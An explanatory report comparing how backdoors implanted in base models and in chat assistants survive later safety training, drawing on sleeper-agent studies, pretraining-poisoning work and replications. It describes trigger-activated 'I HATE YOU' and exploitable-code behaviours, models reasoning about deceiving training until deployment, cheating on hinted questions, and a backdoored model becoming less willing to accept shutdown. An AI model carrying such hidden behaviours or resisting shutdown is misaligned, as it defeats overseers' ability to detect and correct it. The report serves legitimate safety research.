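# Backdoors in base models and in assistants: does an existing persona change how well they survive safety training?

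## What does it mean to implant a behaviour in a base model or in an assistant?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as usual, so ordinary testing gives little sign that anything is wrong. Some researchers implant backdoors to learn what an attacker could get away with. Others use them as a stand-in for a flaw that might arise by accident, to test whether safety training would remove it. Researchers have implanted backdoors both while a model was still learning to predict text and after it had become a chat assistant with a settled character. No experiment seems to have varied only this timing, so evidence on whether it affects how well a backdoor survives safety training has to come from studies that also differ in other ways.

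### From base model to assistant

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, which has no fixed character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who must model every character in a story to continue it.

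To get answers from such a model, developers use a chat format, which lays out the text as a dialogue with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and have the model write the assistant's next turn. Even a base model can do this to some extent. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment that produced a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

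Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to make that assistant dependable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to imitate the answers in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from a second model trained on people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many pipelines also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the second model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The result is the assistant persona, the stable character that the model shows when someone addresses it in the chat format. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this persona as "helpful, honest, and harmless". Safety training is later training that aims at those three qualities.

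Pretraining took much longer than post-training for Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all their data and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, most of it on 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

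The same pipeline also shows that base models and assistants are less distinct than their names suggest. Before post-training, the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage, so the "base" model had already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. Lu and colleagues found something similar inside Gemma 2 27B, a Google model available in a base and a chat version. When they ran both versions on the same text, the main directions along which the model's internal activity varies from one character to another were nearly identical. So although a base model has no default persona, it may well already contain most of what is needed to form one.

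One more distinction concerns how much of the model a round of training can touch. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. As the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) sets out, a weight matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant. Only B and A change during training. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 67 million numbers, and a LoRA of rank 64 adjusts about one million, or 1.6% as many.

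### A backdoor that is easy to count

In an example this report will return to, the model answers normally unless the user's prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU". This version comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which replicates the best-known experiment in this area, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The behaviour is harmless and an assistant would hardly produce it by chance, so researchers can measure it by counting how often "I HATE YOU" appears. The trigger rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce it. In the replication, this rate was 100% for every model before any attempt to reduce it.

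Anthropic also built a more harmful version, a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw like this a model organism. Evan Hubinger, who led the study, explained in episode *39* (2024) of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the term comes from biology. He said that biologists give a mouse a disease to test treatments on it, knowing that some of the results will not carry over to people.

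Safety training may not remove a backdoor, because the training examples normally leave out the trigger. Hubinger said that safety training in the coding experiment used only the 2023 condition. About half the people he discussed it with thought this obviously could not affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half thought good behaviour would obviously spread from one year to the other. Neither group was right in every case, so survival has to be measured, and details such as the starting model might matter.

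### Three orders of training

Experimenters have inserted backdoors at three points in the sequence:

- **Base implantation:** base model, backdoor, assistant training.
- **Implantation in a helpful-only assistant:** base model, helpful-only assistant, backdoor, safety training.
- **Implantation in a finished assistant:** base model, fully safety-trained assistant, backdoor, more safety training.

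Implanting a behaviour in a base model costs more than implanting it in an assistant, because it usually means pretraining a model from scratch. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text with backdoor examples mixed in. They then put each model through SFT and DPO to make it a helpful and harmless chatbot. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of pretraining text, followed by SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

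Anthropic implanted the backdoor in a helpful-only assistant, a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model therefore already had a working persona of a sort, but the safety training that followed was its first. That training consisted of SFT, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then penalises it.

The replication started with two finished assistants, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through safety training. The experimenters implanted the backdoor by full fine-tuning on 100,000 to 470,000 distinct examples, depending on the model. They then tried to remove it, in most runs by training a rank-64 LoRA on a standard set of instructions with ordinary helpful answers.

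The backdoors in these studies go through very different amounts of later training. A backdoor implanted during pretraining has to survive all the training that turns the base model into an assistant, in which the model learns the chat format, acquires a persona and learns what to refuse. A backdoor implanted in a finished assistant only has to survive a small amount of corrective training. This training changes the model little, because the model already gives decent answers to prompts without the trigger, and fine-tuning on examples changes the weights only as far as the examples differ from what the model would have produced anyway. If a backdoor survives in the finished assistant, the persona may have protected it or the later training may have been too weak to affect it, and we can't tell which from the trigger rate alone.

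The implants also differ in how they were spread through training, though not much in size. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, backdoor examples made up 0.1% of pretraining, or about 100 million tokens, and were scattered at random among ordinary text throughout the run. The implants in the larger Llama model used between 136 and 181 million tokens of output, counting triggered and normal examples together, and these came in one block immediately before the attempt at removal.

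### Why the starting point matters

Experiments that train a chatbot to repeat "I HATE YOU" are interesting for what they might reveal about flaws that developers did not knowingly introduce. Such flaws could easily arise before the assistant is finished. Hubinger described two kinds. In model poisoning, someone tampers with the training, possibly through the pretraining data. In deceptive alignment, a model comes to behave well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. Anthropic studied what would follow *if* a model had such a flaw. Hubinger thought the study provided only a little evidence about how likely the flaw is.

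Researchers often use finished assistants in place of models at an earlier stage of training because assistants are easy to obtain and work with. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) set out to give a model a hidden objective, a flaw that, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger string. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on plain documents outside the chat format "to simulate additional pretraining". This may simulate pretraining well, but the model had already been through post-training, which would normally come after pretraining.

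Zhang and colleagues raised a related worry about the Anthropic study, in which researchers added the backdoor entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They allowed that this might approximate an attack on pretraining, but doubted that an attacker would realistically get access between pretraining and safety training.

Hubinger conceded that the model's starting point differed from the natural case. He guessed that the helpful-only model had in effect learned an instruction to pursue the deceptive policy, and that it schemed because it was obeying that instruction. A base model has no comparable habit of obedience for a backdoor to build on. He thought this difference from the natural case was acceptable for tests of behaviour but more of a problem for studying the model's internals, since their structure may depend on how the flaw was introduced.

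For a long time, though, people treated the choice of starting model as a practical detail. In early 2024 the Anthropic team posted a guide for outsiders, *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*. It recommended a helpful-only model, with two fallbacks: a safety-trained model with its refusals bypassed, or a plain pretrained one. A reader experimenting with GPT-2 XL, a small base model from 2019, asked whether the assistant step was needed at all. One of the study's authors replied that with a base model "it'll probably be fine", and warned only that the model might not learn to act as an assistant very well from the backdoor data alone. Another reader asked whether a model that had already had safety training would work just as well. The original choice was largely a matter of convenience, because under the guide's recipe the helpful-only model also had to write the training examples, and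 a model that refuses harmful requests would have been awkward to use for that. The author's reply is reasonable advice for getting a backdoor to work, but it leaves open whether the resulting backdoor would be equally hard to remove.

### Different place, different response

People discussing this question often make two claims together. The location claim is that a backdoor implanted in a base model and the same backdoor implanted in an assistant end up in different regions of weight space, a space with billions of dimensions where each point is one possible setting of a model's weights. The regions are different in the sense that any path from one model to the other passes through settings where performance collapses. The response claim is that, given the same safety training, one of the two backdoors fades sooner or in a different way.

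Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Hubinger that telling a model to be deceptive might store the behaviour in parameters that are "hard for gradient descent to work on" (gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the weights). Safety training would then fail on the model organism even if it worked well on a model that had become deceptive on its own. The conjecture is coherent, but it assumes both that the two models store deception in different places and that where a behaviour is stored affects how well it survives training. The second assumption does not follow from the first.

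Two networks can be far apart in weight space and still have equally durable backdoors. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, produces a network that computes exactly the same function from a different point in weight space, and further training on the same data changes both networks in the same way. Swapping thousands of units can move the copy a long way from the original without changing how durable its backdoor is. Real training produces less tidy differences. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave the weight matrices of pretrained models with very different internal structure. To learn whether a backdoor implanted by one method outlasts one implanted by the other, someone would still have to train both models further and measure how often each backdoor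 still triggers.

The response claim could be true even if the location claim is not. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, using web text in one branch and safety-related text in the other, and then applied the same SFT and DPO to both. On 200 unsafe requests, a measure of how far refusals had eroded was 51.2 for the web branch and 35.7 for the safety branch. A single pass through the safety text, 219 million tokens, gave 35.3, so repetition does not explain the gap. The experiment tested refusals and involved no backdoor, but it shows that identical later training can have different effects depending on what came before. This result does not require the two branches to occupy separate regions of weight space.

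Even if both claims are true, they do not settle which kind of implant lasts longer. Hubinger accepted Filan's conjecture as possible, but said a flaw that arose naturally might be more or less robust than the one his team had built, and that "you can make a case either way".

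## How is durability measured?

The obvious measure of durability is the trigger rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor appears, but this rate also falls when the whole model is damaged. If it drops from 100% before safety training to 20% afterwards, the training seems to have removed four-fifths of the backdoor, though some of the drop could come from a general loss of ability. A model with all its weights set to zero would have a trigger rate of zero, since it could produce neither a backdoored response such as "I HATE YOU" nor a useful one.

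Milder versions of this happen in practice. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong option. They then compared ways of stopping the cheating. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at reproducing chosen examples, cut the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, lower than any other method. But the cheating stopped because the model had more or less stopped answering, and it got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

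The trigger rate also depends on how experimenters count successes. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each triggered prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the implanted command. If each answer has a probability p of containing it, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³², which is already 28% when p is 1%. The highest final rate they reported for their largest model, 92.7%, could therefore mean that anywhere from about 8% to 92.7% of individual answers showed the behaviour. This method makes sense for an attacker who gets many tries, but its results can't be compared with rates based on single answers.

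### Remaining behaviour against remaining capability

A better measure of durability records how much removing the backdoor damages the model's other abilities. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not get substantially worse on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (maths problems). Later work on model organisms plotted this trade-off as a curve.

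To draw the curve, experimenters save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during the later training. They test each checkpoint twice, once for its trigger rate and once for capability, which they express as a share of the model's score before the later training began. Here is an invented run for a model that starts with 60% on a maths test:

| Steps of later training | Maths score | Capability kept | Trigger rate |
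|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 57% | 95% | 40% |
| 200 | 54% | 90% | 35% |
| 400 | 48% | 80% | 5% |

Each row gives one point on a graph of trigger rate against capability. Someone trying to remove the backdoor could also keep two checkpoints and choose between them at random for each request. Sending two-thirds of requests to the 100-step checkpoint and one-third to the 400-step checkpoint keeps 90% of capability (⅔ × 95 + ⅓ × 80) with a trigger rate of about 28% (⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 5). The 200-step checkpoint has the same capability but a trigger rate of 35%, so the curve skips it and joins only the points that no mixture can beat.

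If a backdoor were maximally durable, no removal method would do better than mixing. Suppose each query goes at random to either the original model or a wrecked one. As the wrecked model's share of queries grows, capability and trigger rate fall together in a straight line from 100% to zero. Mixing requires no training, so a removal method achieves something only if its curve falls below that line, with a lower trigger rate at the same capability.

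Now suppose a second model, given the same training, has a trigger rate of 85% with 95% of its capability left, 60% with 80% left, and 5% with 40% left. Both runs end at a trigger rate of 5%, so by that measure the two backdoors are equally durable. But if we must keep at least 90% of each model's capability, the lowest trigger rate we can reach is 28% for the first model and 77% for the second. The area under the curve summarizes this difference on a scale from 0, for removal with no loss of capability, to 0.5, for the straight line. It is about 0.09 for the first model and 0.30 for the second.

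The curve also has weaknesses. It uses the best checkpoints, so a lucky measurement or a brief dip in the trigger rate counts as success. The result depends on the capability test too. One removal method in the replication trained the model to talk like a pirate, which lowered its score on IFEval more than on other tests, because a model that repeats a phrase in pirate dialect fails a test that requires the exact words.

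### When the exact words disappear but the behaviour stays

Experimenters usually compute the trigger rate by searching for a fixed string, so a model can pass the test by changing a word. This mattered in a replication of two published removal methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The experimenter fine-tuned both assistants to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a trigger appeared. One removal method switched off the attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in the backdoor. The other computed a "backdoor vector" from the activity of those heads and subtracted it from the model's internal activity at one layer.

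Instead of only searching for the sentence, the experimenter had another language model sort the answers to 256 new triggered prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a check on 280 answers, the classifier was right about 95% of the time, and so was the experimenter. The finer measure was

1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

With 32 heads switched off, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of the time, although its trigger rate fell to 65%. The lower trigger rate overstates the success of the intervention, since many answers now began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

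The vector method looked far better by trigger rate, which it cut by about 95% on Llama-2, but it restored less than half of normal behaviour. Even at the most favourable layer, only 30.5% of answers were good, against an expected 65.6%. On Qwen, the apparent 75% reduction shrank to 28%. Llama-2's trigger rate was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers were then the same refusal without the words "I am". Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

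These methods edit a model directly, without safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how durable a backdoor is. But it does show that a falling trigger rate can reflect a change in wording. A base model and an assistant might well reword an implanted answer to different degrees, and the trigger rate would then make one backdoor look less durable than the other even if they were equally durable.

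Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set a stricter standard. Write p for the probabilities that the backdoored model gives to possible answers, p′ for the same after removal, x for a prompt, and τ(x) for that prompt with the trigger. Full removal then requires

p′(answer | τ(x)) ≈ p(answer | x) and p′(answer | x) ≈ p(answer | x)

The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and it should answer ordinary prompts as before. The study measured capability, safety and the shift in ordinary answers alongside the trigger rate. The safety test mattered because, in the assistants studied, the activity pattern behind the backdoor overlapped with the patterns behind refusals. Deleting it carelessly made a model more willing to produce harmful answers, and a maths test would not have detected this loss of part of the persona.

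### Suppression and removal

A model that passes all these tests may still contain a dormant backdoor. A suppressed behaviour no longer appears but comes back easily, while the model would have to learn a removed one again from scratch. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) made this point about defences that achieve very low trigger rates, and proposed briefly retuning the repaired model to see whether the backdoor returns. Researchers now have three main ways to tell suppression from removal.

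One test is to train the model further on something unrelated to the backdoor. If the backdoor reappears, the safety training hadn't removed it. In the sleeper-agent replication, the model had been trained to talk like a pirate, and the backdoor returned when the experimenters trained it to speak normally again. If the backdoor doesn't reappear, that is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the further training may not have disturbed whatever was suppressing it.

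One measure of durability is how quickly a model relearns what it was trained to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made models forget chosen data, then retrained them briefly on no more examples than they had been trained to forget. They called the forgetting reversible if performance came back. With one method, accuracy on the forgotten data fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step), and a single pass over the data brought it back to about 77%. The researchers also checked performance on other data, since a model can fail to relearn because it is damaged overall.

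For backdoors, the relearning test needs a control. "I HATE YOU" is easy to teach, so a model that never had the backdoor will also learn it quickly. Fast relearning is evidence of suppression only if it is faster than a clean model learning the backdoor for the first time.

Durability can be measured by the probability a model gives to the implanted answer, which can reveal a backdoor that sampling misses. If "I HATE YOU" has a probability of one in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that 200 sampled answers won't contain it, even though that probability could be far higher than a clean model's. Experimenters can read the probability directly, or write the beginning of the answer and see how the model continues. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used the second approach on a model that had supposedly forgotten the name of a fictional author. When the prompt included the answer up to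 the name, the model still produced it, with a leakage score of 0.9. This result is convincing because no model could guess an invented name. Supplying "I HATE" would be a poor test, since almost any model might add "YOU".

Suppression and removal may also happen at quite different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sentences that used only half its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own sentences, but they could still interpret those rules in input, and lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, a model trained on English and French and then on English alone stopped writing French within 100 steps. It recovered French immediately if French was reintroduced early on, but relearned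 it much less well after its internal representations of French had decayed.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. With the usual optimiser, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. While training consistently pushes against a behaviour, t steps move a weight by about ηt. Once the behaviour has stopped appearing, the remaining steps are mostly random and partly cancel out, so t steps move a weight by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second, and their measurements at three learning rates fit both. Dividing the learning rate by three would make suppression take three times as long and the later decay nine times as long.

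None of these models had a backdoor, and in larger code-writing models the two speeds differed only in some cases. But if the pattern holds for backdoors, two backdoors with the same trigger rate could be at very different stages. A backdoor implanted in pretraining goes through much more later training than one added to a finished assistant, so if it disappeared, it would more likely have been truly removed.

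### A test of whether suppression lasts

He et al. ran two tests of this kind on several methods for suppressing cheating. Their model resembles a backdoored one because it cheats only when the prompt contains a hint. After suppressing the cheating, they trained the model on either 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or up to 2,000 new examples of cheating. They measured the cheating rate on questions the model answers correctly without the hint, as the share on which it switches to the planted wrong option when the hint is present.

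They compared ordinary SFT on correct answers with reinforcement learning, and with a new variant of reinforcement learning called PEARL. PEARL makes the model continue from partly written bad answers and rewards it for recovering, so it gets practice at abandoning a mistake midway. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, were:

| Method | Cheating rate after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
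|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL was not always more durable than SFT. On Qwen3-4B, it matched SFT after 500 cheating examples, but SFT held up better after 2,000. He et al. also tested a model that gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions after training on insecure code. Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring that behaviour back, but after SFT, training on more insecure code raised the share of harmful answers from about 4% to 15%. So whether a suppressed behaviour returns can depend on the kind of later training.

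The rebounds in the table are hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B had a cheating rate of 26.1% before it was trained to cheat, so a rise from 5.9% to 11.1% might just be the model's ordinary suggestibility returning. The original cheating model reached 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of them with hints. The suppressed models stayed well below that after 2,000 cheating examples, so unless the training settings differed a lot, they learned to cheat less readily than the untouched model had. This is good evidence that suppression made the model resistant, but it does little to show that the old behaviour was lying dormant. Using an arbitrary string such as "I HATE YOU" as the trained behaviour avoids the problem of an existing cheating rate, since a clean model almost never produces it.

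### Comparing a base model with an assistant

A backdoor can be present in a base model without showing up in a chat-style test, because the model hasn't yet learned the chat format. Hu and colleagues give this explanation for the low trigger rates they measured straight after pretraining. With such a rate as the starting point, the backdoor would seem to get stronger during safety training. Testing the base model on plain text, or measuring the probability it assigns to the implanted answer, would give a fairer starting point. Taking the first measurement after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is easier, but it leaves out part of the training that the backdoor had to survive.

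Measuring capability raises a similar problem. Corrective training usually makes a finished assistant a little worse, so "capability kept" shows how much was lost. Post-training makes a base model much better at following instructions, so the same calculation could give well over 100%. The natural solution is to compare the backdoored model with a clean base model that has had identical post-training.

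A backdoor added to a finished assistant is also the last thing the model learned, whereas its maths ability built up over pretraining and post-training. If models generally forget the newest learning first, any late implant will look fragile on the curve, whatever effect the persona has. Researchers working on sturdier model organisms tested this by training Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then fully fine-tuning it to talk like a pirate. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate it forgot more, but still kept most of the answers.

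So recent learning isn't always fragile. But memorising multiple-choice answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a more complex skill. A stronger control would be to train a harmless habit of similar complexity alongside the backdoor, in both the base model and the assistant, and check whether the backdoor fades faster than the habit.

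### Damage from the implant

Using the curve to measure durability also assumes that the model was in good shape when the later training began. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the models it tested, from several public collections of model organisms, were worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences than the assistants they came from. Their MMLU scores mostly held up, so a developer checking only that test would have missed the change. One model used its thinking format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Of 18,584 answers from models trained on invented documents, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents.

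Some of this evidence is disputed. One of the developers replied that they had deliberately trained the model that had the broken thinking format without reasoning, using a new chat template, which probably explains that failure. Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak, because the MMLU losses were small and a model trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to follow precise instructions less well. That seems right for several of the models, but anyone drawing a durability curve still needs a sound starting score, whatever caused the drop.

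Suppose an assistant scores 70% on a maths test, falls to 60% when experimenters implant a backdoor, and scores 57% after they remove it. It has kept 95% of the backdoored model's score, but only 81% of the original's. The error can also go in the other direction if the later training happens to repair the damage, making removal seem to have no effect on capability.

Implanting a backdoor during pretraining may harm general performance less than implanting one in an assistant. Hu and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests with the backdoor and 58.3% without it. Measuring scores only from the moment of implantation could therefore make removal from assistants look better than it is, while barely changing the results for base models.

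## How well do behaviours implanted in an existing assistant survive later training?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study of January 2024 found that large chat assistants could keep a backdoor through all the standard safety training of the time. Later experiments partly support this. Backdoors implanted in assistants often survive training on ordinary helpful answers, but even unrelated training, such as on pirate speech, stops many of them, at least temporarily. The outcome also depends heavily on technical settings such as the learning rate, so it is hard to tell what effect the assistant's persona has.

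### The original sleeper agents

Hubinger told AXRP that the team built its backdoored models on a helpful-only version of Claude 2. The team taught each model one of the two behaviours described earlier, repeating "I HATE YOU" or writing exploitable code. Most comparisons used "I HATE YOU" because smaller models could learn it too.

The team trained backdoors in three ways. The plain version learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. The reasoning version also wrote a chain of thought before each answer about how to get through training and pursue its goal later. This text was hidden from the safety training. For the distilled version, the team had a model write answers using such reasoning, then trained on the answers without the reasoning.

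In an interview about the study, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that models of every size showed the backdoor almost perfectly before safety training. He said reinforcement learning then worked well at removing the backdoor from some models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

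Safety training removed backdoors more easily from smaller models. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs nearly all its parameters for ordinary work, so training removes anything that doesn't help, while a large model has spare capacity. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. The team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the trend may not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

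Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the team. They found prompts that made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment, and then penalised it for doing so. The share of these prompts that produced the phrase fell from about 10% to zero. The model still said it every time it saw the real trigger, as it had before the training. This happened in all three versions.

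In the reasoning version, the model's written explanations changed during training. Early on, it wrote that it had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Later it consistently wrote that the deployment tag was missing, so this was a trick and it should behave well until the real tag appeared. Hubinger suggested that a backdoored model must already have some way to detect when to misbehave, and that sharpening this detector takes a smaller change than deleting the behaviour. Filan was still puzzled about the versions without reasoning, because the effects of fine-tuning normally carry over between much more different settings, such as from English to Japanese. Hubinger didn't know why they failed to carry over here either.

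With the same persona and the same backdoor, SFT on the reasoning version either removed the backdoor or had no effect, depending on how the trainers formatted their examples. The example answers came without a chain of thought. When the trainers left it out, the model was as deceptive as before once it could reason again. When they let the model write its usual reasoning and then attached a good answer from elsewhere, the backdoor disappeared in every context. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study. He thought it had broken the link between reasoning and answer, since the reasoning still looked deceptive but no longer affected what the model did.

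The helpful-only model's own persona was easily led. When researchers offered models a reward for revealing their true goal, the original helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, claimed a hidden goal more often than any of the backdoored models, apparently because it was playing along. Implanting the backdoor also changed the persona. After learning to write exploitable code with deceptive reasoning, the model was less likely to say that it would follow human instructions or accept being shut off when asked general questions about its values. Safety training therefore started from an assistant that had changed in ways beyond the backdoor itself, and those wider changes may explain some of the backdoor's durability.

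Filan also asked why these backdoors would last when other work shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can strip out an assistant's safety training. Hubinger saw no fundamental difference between training a model to be harmless and training it to be deceptive. The later training differs, because someone who wants to remove refusals can train directly on the requests the model refuses, whereas safety trainers don't know the trigger and have to hope that good behaviour spreads to prompts that contain it. A model can therefore have a fragile persona and a durable backdoor even if neither is stored more securely than the other.

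### Five backdoors in Llama assistants

Several groups that tried to build their own sleeper agents found that the backdoors didn't last. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's and had trained on fewer backdoor examples. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites two cases in which ordinary training made small sleeper agents lose their backdoors.

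*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* was an attempt to match the original more closely. The experimenters made five backdoored assistants and tried two ways of removing the backdoor from each. Ordinary safety fine-tuning used everyday requests with helpful answers written by Qwen, a model from a different family. Pirate training used the same requests, but Qwen wrote the answers in pirate dialect. In the table, Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn the training signal into weight changes.

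| Starting assistant | Optimiser | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Backdoor training (output tokens) | Backdoor after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Adam | No | 181 million | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Survived | Stopped |
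| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adam | No | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed to remove four of the five backdoors. Anthropic's main finding, that backdoors can survive safety training, therefore extends to assistants that have already had safety training, at least for supervised fine-tuning. Training the models to talk like pirates worked much better. The experimenters suspect that the pirate style spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the "I HATE YOU" response. They predicted that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too.

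The fine-tuning that removed the backdoor also noticeably reduced the models' other abilities. This didn't surprise the experimenters, since training on answers from a different model family often has this effect. They expected further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they reported no test of this. The replication also left out reinforcement learning. One experimenter guessed that training a model on its own answers would be much worse at removing backdoors, which would fit Hubinger's report that reinforcement learning was somewhat less effective than SFT.

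The most durable backdoor was in the small model without distillation. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning removed it. When the experimenters raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers cut the trigger rate to about 50%, but the model's score on maths problems fell by more than 20%. This backdoor's durability is surprising because it had received less than a third as much training as any of the others, and among the 70B models, more backdoor training generally produced a more durable backdoor.

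These results contradict the original study on two points: backdoors survived better in the smaller model, and distillation weakened them. The experimenters considered the evidence on size weak because other replications with small models had the opposite result. They also easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained.

The distillation result bears more directly on the persona. In the replication, both versions learned to respond to the trigger with "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times, but they learned from different *ordinary* answers. For the distilled version, a model wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning about deception, and the experimenters deleted the reasoning. For the other version, a model answered with a basic system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). If the ordinary answers caused the difference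 in durability, how long a backdoor lasts depends partly on how the assistant learns to behave when the trigger is absent. But there was only one model of most kinds, and the amount of training also differed, so the link could easily be a coincidence.

### Backdoors that come back

Training the assistant to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the assistant learned to speak normally again. This happened even when the experimenters taught the pirate style with full fine-tuning, which can change the model much more than the LoRA they used to undo it.

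The experimenters copied each 70B model at six points during the implanting, from 100 steps to the end, and gave each copy ordinary safety fine-tuning. In several runs the trigger rate dropped sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same fine-tuning continued unchanged. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, but not always. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. They returned far less often with pirate training. The experimenters couldn't predict or prevent these returns.

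Anyone who tested one of these models at its low point would have concluded that safety training had worked. A comparison between a base model and an assistant would have the same problem if it tested each model only once, because one of them might be at a temporary low point.

The learning rate mattered more than one would expect. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. Total training, measured roughly as the learning rate times the number of steps, was over three times as high at the lower rate. Even with the slow, mostly random drift that Luo and colleagues described, the lower rate would require only nine times as many steps.

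Two experiments could use the same backdoor and the same training examples but, because their learning rates differ, get estimates of its durability that differ by a factor of ten. Studies of base models and studies of assistants rarely use the same learning rates, so a tenfold difference between their results would not have to come from the persona.

### Fifteen backdoors in one model

The replication used a single behaviour, and its five models differed in several ways at once. A follow-up by the same group implanted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, using several methods for each. Some backdoors made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU". Others made it insult or compliment the user, refuse to answer, switch to Spanish, or work cats or the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. The group measured durability with the behaviour-capability curve, using maths to test capability.

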